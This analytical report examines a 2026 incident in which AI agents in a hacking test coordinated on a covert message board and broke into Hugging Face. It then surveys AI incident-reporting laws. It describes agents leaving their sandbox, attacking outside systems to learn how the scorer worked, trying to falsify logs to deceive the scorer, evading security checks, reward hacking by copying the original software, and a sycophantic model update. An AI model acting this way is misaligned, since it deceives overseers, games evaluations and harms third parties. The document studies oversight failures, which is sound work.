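Agents had built a new message board by 8 July. OpenAI notes that it had trained these agents during the weeks when the first board was running. Repairing the service therefore didn't remove whatever they had learned. Knowing about the board might have led leaders to ask what the agents had learned from it before letting them continue.

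The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. According to WIRED, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote of the July investigation that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". Both statements can be true, because a team knew and the people running the response did not. This fits what Vaughan called structural secrecy, since nothing published so far shows that anyone hid the board from them.

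### Gaps in monitoring

OpenAI blames the incident partly on how its models had learned to behave and partly on missing safeguards, including monitoring. The models write out their reasoning as they work, and automated monitors can check this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of trouble. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already used such monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding, but not on these tests.

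Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, since the company took a week to learn that its own agents were responsible for the break-in. WIRED quotes Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy asking why OpenAI was not watching the tests closely if it already had signs that agents were attacking the shared service.

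OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from reviewing the incident to make its monitors better at detecting the same kinds of behaviour. If the current monitors include those improvements, their success on this incident does not show how well they would catch an unfamiliar one. False alarms matter too, because staff who receive too many may start to ignore alerts.

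### Warnings that stayed with the people who saw them

Better monitors might not have been enough. In late May, a team saw the forbidden activity for itself. The alert on 27 June worked, and the people who investigated it found the message board, but the test went on. These were failures of escalation, and OpenAI has accepted that weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early signs contributed to the incident. Its blog post says some signs "should have" triggered an earlier response, whereas the technical report says only that they "could have".

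WIRED asked why staff who knew about the board had apparently not told Stuckey and other leaders. An OpenAI spokesperson repeated the statement about hindsight and said work on coordination was continuing.

One possible reason is that the staff did not think the behaviour was serious. OpenAI describes cheating by its models as a constant problem and says it has fixed the vast majority of the cheats it has observed. People who are used to cheating, as shuttle managers were used to foam strikes, have less reason to report another example. Responders would also expect some hacking in a test of hacking ability.

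Another possibility is that it was unclear who should deal with the behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behaviour may not fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents. A security specialist could have seen the message board as a research problem, while a researcher could have assumed that security staff were dealing with it. OpenAI is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop a test.

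### A warning that reached executives

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated New York Times article, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the break-in because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed.

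The employees spoke anonymously, but the newspaper saw the messages. Their complaint also closely matches the gap in monitoring that OpenAI later identified. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them.

Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați*, a Romanian summary of a November 2026 Reuters report, cites five people who said that OpenAI's executives and board had also heard other security concerns, such as overly broad access to internal documents. OpenAI responded that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access. Because these concerns were mostly about leaks and spying, the emails are stronger evidence that leaders had reason to expect agents to break out of a test.

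Clearer rules on escalation would have helped with the message board, but less with the two employees, who had already reached people with the authority to act. Those people put the schedule ahead of the warning, as Perrow thought had happened with the Challenger engineers' warning.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending some 70,000 messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Forlini reports that they concluded the agents already had a way to produce answers to the test, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so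 that it would accept those answers.

OpenAI asked the investigators to cover only 7 to 13 July, so their work gives independent evidence about the agents, but not about what staff did in May and June or why the tests resumed. Outsiders depend mostly on OpenAI's own account for that. The company has legal reasons to choose its words carefully, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed it and 15 states have asked it to preserve evidence. It may also prefer to say that its leaders did not know about the board, rather than that they knew and carried on.

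Critics had asked for more openness from the start. In July, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wanted OpenAI to share far more detail so that others could learn from the case. After the reports came out, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a forum post about the findings, blamed OpenAI's restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB. Wijk and his colleagues, however, stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where their report noted it.

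### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three allege that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information.

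According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, the third employee, Jasmine Wang, wrote that it is impossible to build advanced AI safely "if the people closest to the risks are afraid to speak". Korbak said OpenAI gave him no details of what he had done wrong and put nothing in writing.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. Even if OpenAI had sound reasons for the dismissals, colleagues who do not know those reasons may conclude that talking to outside investigators is risky. So far, though, the claim that the dismissals have silenced anyone comes from the people OpenAI dismissed. The dismissals also cannot explain the silence of May and June, because they happened later.

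### Testers with a feeling and metrics with numbers

OpenAI overrode an internal warning when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the model scored well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches specifically measured sycophancy. The company decided that the favourable results outweighed the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

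Like the engineers who opposed Challenger's launch, the testers could not quantify their concerns. The numbers that favoured release were also less reassuring than they looked. People often enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model may do well in a trial that measures how much users like it, and OpenAI could have taken high scores caused by sycophancy as evidence of success.

The update reached the public, so it was more than a near-miss. OpenAI later said it would be willing to block a launch because of testers' impressions, even when the metrics looked good.

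### Incidents that companies found months later

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the problem arose earlier in the process. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the company disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in wrongly configured tests dating back to April. DT Next reports that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta had all attacked outside systems without their developers' knowledge.

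Employees cannot escalate an event they don't know about, so a rule requiring Anthropic's staff to report breaches would have made no difference until someone looked at the records of those tests.

Several companies disclosed such incidents soon after OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta announced theirs in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and WIRED adds the Chinese company Moonshot. The timing suggests that companies found the incidents because they had started looking. A company that reported none in the first half of 2026 may therefore have had none, or may not have checked.

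### When internal results stopped the work

OpenAI has also acted on bad results. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, on the latest models it intended to release. It said in late August that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that the work on safeguards had caused significant costs and delays.

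In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is close to a textbook response to a near-miss, because an internal test result led OpenAI to shelve the model before it could harm the public.

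OpenAI responded very differently to a smaller event in September than it had in May. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training got round a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other work with its most capable models. The Associated Press connected the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, so the September event may not have been the only reason for it.

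These cases show that test results can reach people with authority at OpenAI and change what they do. But all of the cases followed a public disaster. Airlines, too, improved after accidents and frightening near-misses. It is not yet clear whether OpenAI will still act on test results after a few quiet years. Outsiders are also more likely to hear about a cancelled launch than about a test result that executives saw and decided to accept.

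### Are AI leaders overconfident?

One explanation for the failures in 2026 is that AI leaders mostly see test scores and successful launches, and so underestimate both the risk and the difficulty of controlling their models. The article that Financiarul summarises makes part of this argument, saying that companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and rely on other AI models to set them up and monitor them, so people can watch the scores rise without properly seeing what unwanted behaviour the model is learning.

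A score may not show how a model earned it. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. Someone who looked only at the result would have thought the agent had succeeded, just as the director of the invented water company received the same report whether or not the project had needed three rescues.

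Successful launches can also be misleading. A company that has released ten models without a disaster has even less evidence of safety than NASA had after 24 shuttle flights, particularly if each new model can do things the earlier ones could not.

Still, a good deal of evidence suggests that AI leaders are aware of the danger. Some executives of the leading companies have publicly called for slower development, according to KJZZ. OpenAI has a group of safety leaders who assess its models' abilities and safeguards and advise its management, and a board committee that oversees safety and security. The executives who received the two employees' emails had heard about the gap in monitoring.

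A person can believe that AI in general is dangerous while assuming that this week's test is under control. OpenAI could therefore underestimate its own models even after spending years warning the world about rapid progress in AI, a combination that WIRED found perplexing. Similarly, managers at NASA knew that spaceflight was dangerous, but many did not expect the O-rings to fail.

Other critics blamed competition and poor practice more than misjudgement. Joshua Saxe of the security firm Abundant Security told the New York Times that OpenAI seemed to have focused more on beating its competitors than on securing its systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, blamed very bad security and sloppy training. He thought the problem was partly specific to OpenAI, but said other companies were not much better.

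The overconfidence argument explains some decisions better than others. It fits the GPT-4o update, where leaders trusted good scores over testers' doubts, and it may fit the decision to resume tests on 7 July, when leaders lacked an important fact. The reply to the two employees looks more like a choice to accept a risk to meet a deadline, though executives who thought the risk was small would have found that choice easier. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know what executives thought the risks were before each decision, and companies rarely publish this.

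### Records that nobody has time to read

Much of this resembles what happened in older industries. People came to treat anomalies as routine, knowledge stayed in one part of the organisation, and a warning conflicted with a deadline.

The agents' incentives also resemble those of employees. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined the scoring of OpenAI's July test. Financiarul reports that an agent that could not find an answer failed whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so trying to cheat carried no extra penalty. Levitt and Snyder's model implies that an employer should pay more for an honest early warning than for a failure that nobody announced. OpenAI is now making wider use of scoring that rewards agents for stopping safely or pointing out that a task is broken.

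AI developers also have an advantage over most other industries because they can keep a detailed record of what an agent did and often the reasoning it wrote down. Investigators could not replay a nurse's shift to find the moment she picked up the wrong bag of fluid and put it back. OpenAI reviewed millions of its models' past attempts at tasks, including attempts that nobody had reported.

One person would need nearly 15 working weeks to read the 70,000 messages from one week in July, at 30 seconds each. Companies therefore need automated monitors to filter the messages first, as first-level managers do in an ordinary hierarchy.

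In an invented example, a monitor checks a million transcripts, 100 of which contain dangerous behaviour. It catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, so staff receive 90 real warnings and about 1,000 false ones. Checking them all at 15 minutes each takes more than 270 hours, and staff never see the ten dangerous transcripts the monitor missed. If the monitor wrongly flags one in 100 instead, staff have to find the 90 real warnings among about 10,000 false ones.

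A second monitor built from a similar model may miss the same problems as the first, just as managers with similar training can. Monitors that read an agent's reasoning depend on that reasoning being legible and reasonably honest. Korbak says he had spent months warning OpenAI that it was losing the ability to see what its agents were thinking.

AI agents may also interfere with the record. METR and Redwood found that some had tried to alter the logs of their own actions to deceive the automated scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its scorers and monitors used.

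Unlike an O-ring, an AI model in training can learn from a near-miss. If it earns a reward by breaking a rule, training makes it more likely to break the rule again. OpenAI found that agents' attempts to probe forbidden parts of their environment increased during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the incident. In an experiment that Financiarul describes, Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for taking shortcuts on tasks with known loopholes, and the model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations. Cheating that does no harm in one exercise can therefore be a precursor to rule-breaking in other settings.

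AI developers have no settled model of how accidents happen. Nuclear regulators can estimate how close an event came to damaging a reactor because they have mapped the known sequences of failures. Nobody had done the same for AI, so in late May the team had no comparable way to estimate how close a message board was to leading to a break-in at another company.

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Impossible tasks, at least, were common. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also trains its models to be persistent, because persistence is useful. If two of the three conditions were normal, the combination may have been less rare than OpenAI suggests.

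## Rules that make AI companies pass warnings upward

When a team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet in late May 2026, a California law already gave some of the company's staff an anonymous way to warn its directors, but did not require them to use it. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have written rules on what AI companies must tell the authorities, and some of these laws also cover how warnings are passed on inside the company.

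### From staff to directors

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or started training an AI model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Some duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must let a "covered employee" report a danger anonymously. It must update that person every month on its investigation and on what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report. The monthly updates may weaken the belief that nobody acts on reports, and sharing the reports themselves gives middle managers less chance to leave things out.

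A quarter can be too long to wait, though. Agents broke into Hugging Face 46 days after the team saw them online. If a team member had used the channel on the day of the sighting, a briefing at the end of June would have reached the directors before the break-in, but one at the end of July would not.

The channel is also narrow, covering only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To use it, they must believe in good faith that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An employee who has only seen agents leaving one another notes may well decide that this does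 not qualify.

SB 53 forbids retaliation against covered employees who report certain safety concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or another covered employee with authority to investigate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The provision does not mention outside researchers, so it may not protect someone fired for reporting a concern to a research group such as METR. California's general whistleblower law still applies.

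Illinois will also require an anonymous channel and forbid retaliation, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). New York's final law has no section on reports by staff.

### From companies to authorities

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. It is any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changes or removes them, and this results in death or injury.
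- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* set much shorter deadlines than California. In Europe, the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act.

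| Where | Who must report | To whom, and how fast | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovering the incident | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
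| Illinois | Frontier developers | The emergency management agency and the attorney general, within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| European Union | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |

All three states also give companies 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European code gives companies two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that, for infrastructure, a reasonable suspicion that the model was the cause is enough for the two-day deadline to apply.

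The start date of Illinois's incident-reporting duty is open to some doubt. The Act's 2028 date applies to safety frameworks and audits, not to incident reports, but a summary in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read as starting the reporting duty that year.

### A test that goes wrong and harms nobody

Suppose a model in an internal test exploits a software flaw, reaches the internet against its developer's instructions and does no damage. The developer would usually not have to report this as an incident under any of the three state laws. Only the fourth trigger can apply when nobody is hurt, and it requires deception, which getting through a barrier does not necessarily involve. If the model also falsified its logs to hide what it had done, the developer might have to report it, but only if the behaviour showed a materially increased risk of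 catastrophe.

Earlier drafts of the California and New York laws would have covered more near-misses. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that late amendments required loss of control to cause death or injury before it counted. New York's original text covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, and critical failures of technical or administrative controls, according to the National Law Review. Either provision could have covered the model in this example. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the narrower final version in March 2026. New York's new office can still consider further reporting requirements, so it may be able to restore coverage of some near-misses.

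The European duty probably would not apply either, because it concerns serious incidents and this one did no harm. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* says the code leaves the reporting criteria unclear. The European Commission does expect companies to track information that might point to a serious incident before one happens, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A company might therefore have to record the test without having to tell anyone about it.

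Large developers must also send each state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A company could mention the failed test in this summary, but the laws do not require it to list individual events.

### Whether the rules covered the Hugging Face attack

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* omits the law's fourth trigger for reporting when it says that California requires companies to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also says that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test measured hacking.

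OpenAI may still have had no duty to report the attack. According to The Next Web, METR and Redwood found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. A regulator could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI to get round its monitoring. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to satisfy a scorer, and that nothing they did showed a greater risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The law does not clearly settle the matter. A spokesperson said OpenAI had nonetheless communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the attack.

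The Next Web also argues that Europe's duty may not have applied, because it begins once a company places a model on the market, and the model that carried out most of the attack was never released. But OpenAI says that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part. If that model was on the European market at the time of the attack, the argument is weaker, though OpenAI was testing it without its usual safeguards. Either way, the AI Office could not yet enforce the rules when the attack took place in July 2026. It could do so only from August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

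Shorter deadlines would not have made much difference. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and announced it the next day, well within the deadlines in all four places. The damaging delay came earlier, before the company's leaders learned what the team knew.

In New York and Illinois, the reporting period begins when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot wait until it is certain to report. Neither law defines whose knowledge counts as the developer's. If courts decide that a single team's knowledge is enough, companies will have a strong reason to make sure teams tell someone senior about incidents.

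### Who checks that companies comply

A regulator that depends on companies' reports may not find out when a company fails to send one. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue.

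From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit covers the Act's section on safety frameworks, not its section on reporting incidents, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported every incident. But each framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical incidents, and the auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over them. An auditor could therefore discover that on-call staff had no clear route to anyone who could stop a test.

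### What companies have promised to do

OpenAI's plan comes closer to covering near-misses than any of these laws. In August 2026, the company described a system that aims to alert security and research staff within 30 minutes when a monitor detects worrying behaviour. The most severe alerts go to someone on call at any hour. If the teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

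This reverses the burden of proof, because uncertainty is now a reason to stop. But the new rule might not have stopped the test in June, because on-call staff had already traced that alert to a hacking test. The rule would help only if staff understood that even a correct, expected alert can be a reason to pause.

OpenAI said it had extended its monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models. The pause still depended on people, because OpenAI had not finished a system to end tests if nobody answered an alert. It had also not finished its central escalation procedure, which will name the teams that must respond and the people who can approve a restart. The procedure's planned triggers include attempts to get past a boundary, so it should include the harmless test that the laws don't cover.

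OpenAI's promise could become enforceable if the company put the procedure in its published safety framework, because California can fine large developers for failing to follow their own frameworks. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

In September, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). An evaluator already in place in May could have asked about the message board before the attack. METR and Redwood arrived after the attack, and their remit covered a single week. The value of the pledges will depend on which records the evaluators can see and whether they can take a concern to the board or a regulator without a manager's permission.

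On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is not legally enforceable. OpenAI already had a board committee for safety and security before the attack, so creating one does not ensure that warnings reach it.

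The evaluators and the accord were still commitments when the companies announced them. Of the measures, OpenAI's wider monitoring has the best evidence of being in place, though that evidence comes from OpenAI itself.

### Should companies report near-misses to one another?

In 2026, several AI companies found that their models had attacked outside systems during tests. If the first company to notice had been required to warn the others, they could have checked their own tests sooner. Aviation built its confidential reporting system after one airline had a near-miss and another airline's plane later crashed in similar circumstances. A shared record of AI incidents could also help answer KQED's question of how often models in development have escaped without anyone outside the company hearing of it.

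Requiring companies to report incidents to outsiders might also improve communication inside them. If OpenAI had been required to report unauthorised internet access within 72 hours, someone would probably have had to explain the events of late May to a lawyer or an executive.

Companies have reason to fear legal trouble, as Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI shows. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. The American laws exempt incident reports from public records requests but do not promise immunity. In Illinois, reports go directly to the attorney general, who can sue the company. California's emergency office may pass them to other state agencies. Pilots, by contrast, report to NASA, which cannot punish them. AI companies might be more candid with a similar body. Lawmakers could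 deny protection for events that harmed outsiders, much as the aviation scheme excludes accidents.

A report can also help attackers if it describes a flaw that nobody has fixed. OpenAI addressed this risk in July by privately telling the maker of the affected software about one of the flaws its agents had used. A reporting scheme could likewise tell the maker privately first, then share the details more widely once the flaw is fixed.

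Trade secrets are harder to protect without losing the lesson. California and New York will publish annual summaries of incidents with names removed, but only a few companies train the largest models, so readers could identify the source of a detailed account. A vague account would be of little use to engineers at other companies. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. Other developers could learn much more from these records, but publishing them would also expose more secrets and methods of attack.

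The number of reports would depend on how the rules define a reportable event. Suppose five companies each record a million test attempts a month, and a model breaks a limit in one attempt out of 10,000. That would produce 500 reports a month, which about six full-time analysts could read at two hours each. If the definition also covered minor cheating, and this happened in one attempt out of 100, there would be 50,000 reports and work for more than 600 analysts. A scheme could instead require an immediate report only when a model gets through a barrier meant to contain it, and a monthly count of lesser events along with the number of tests.
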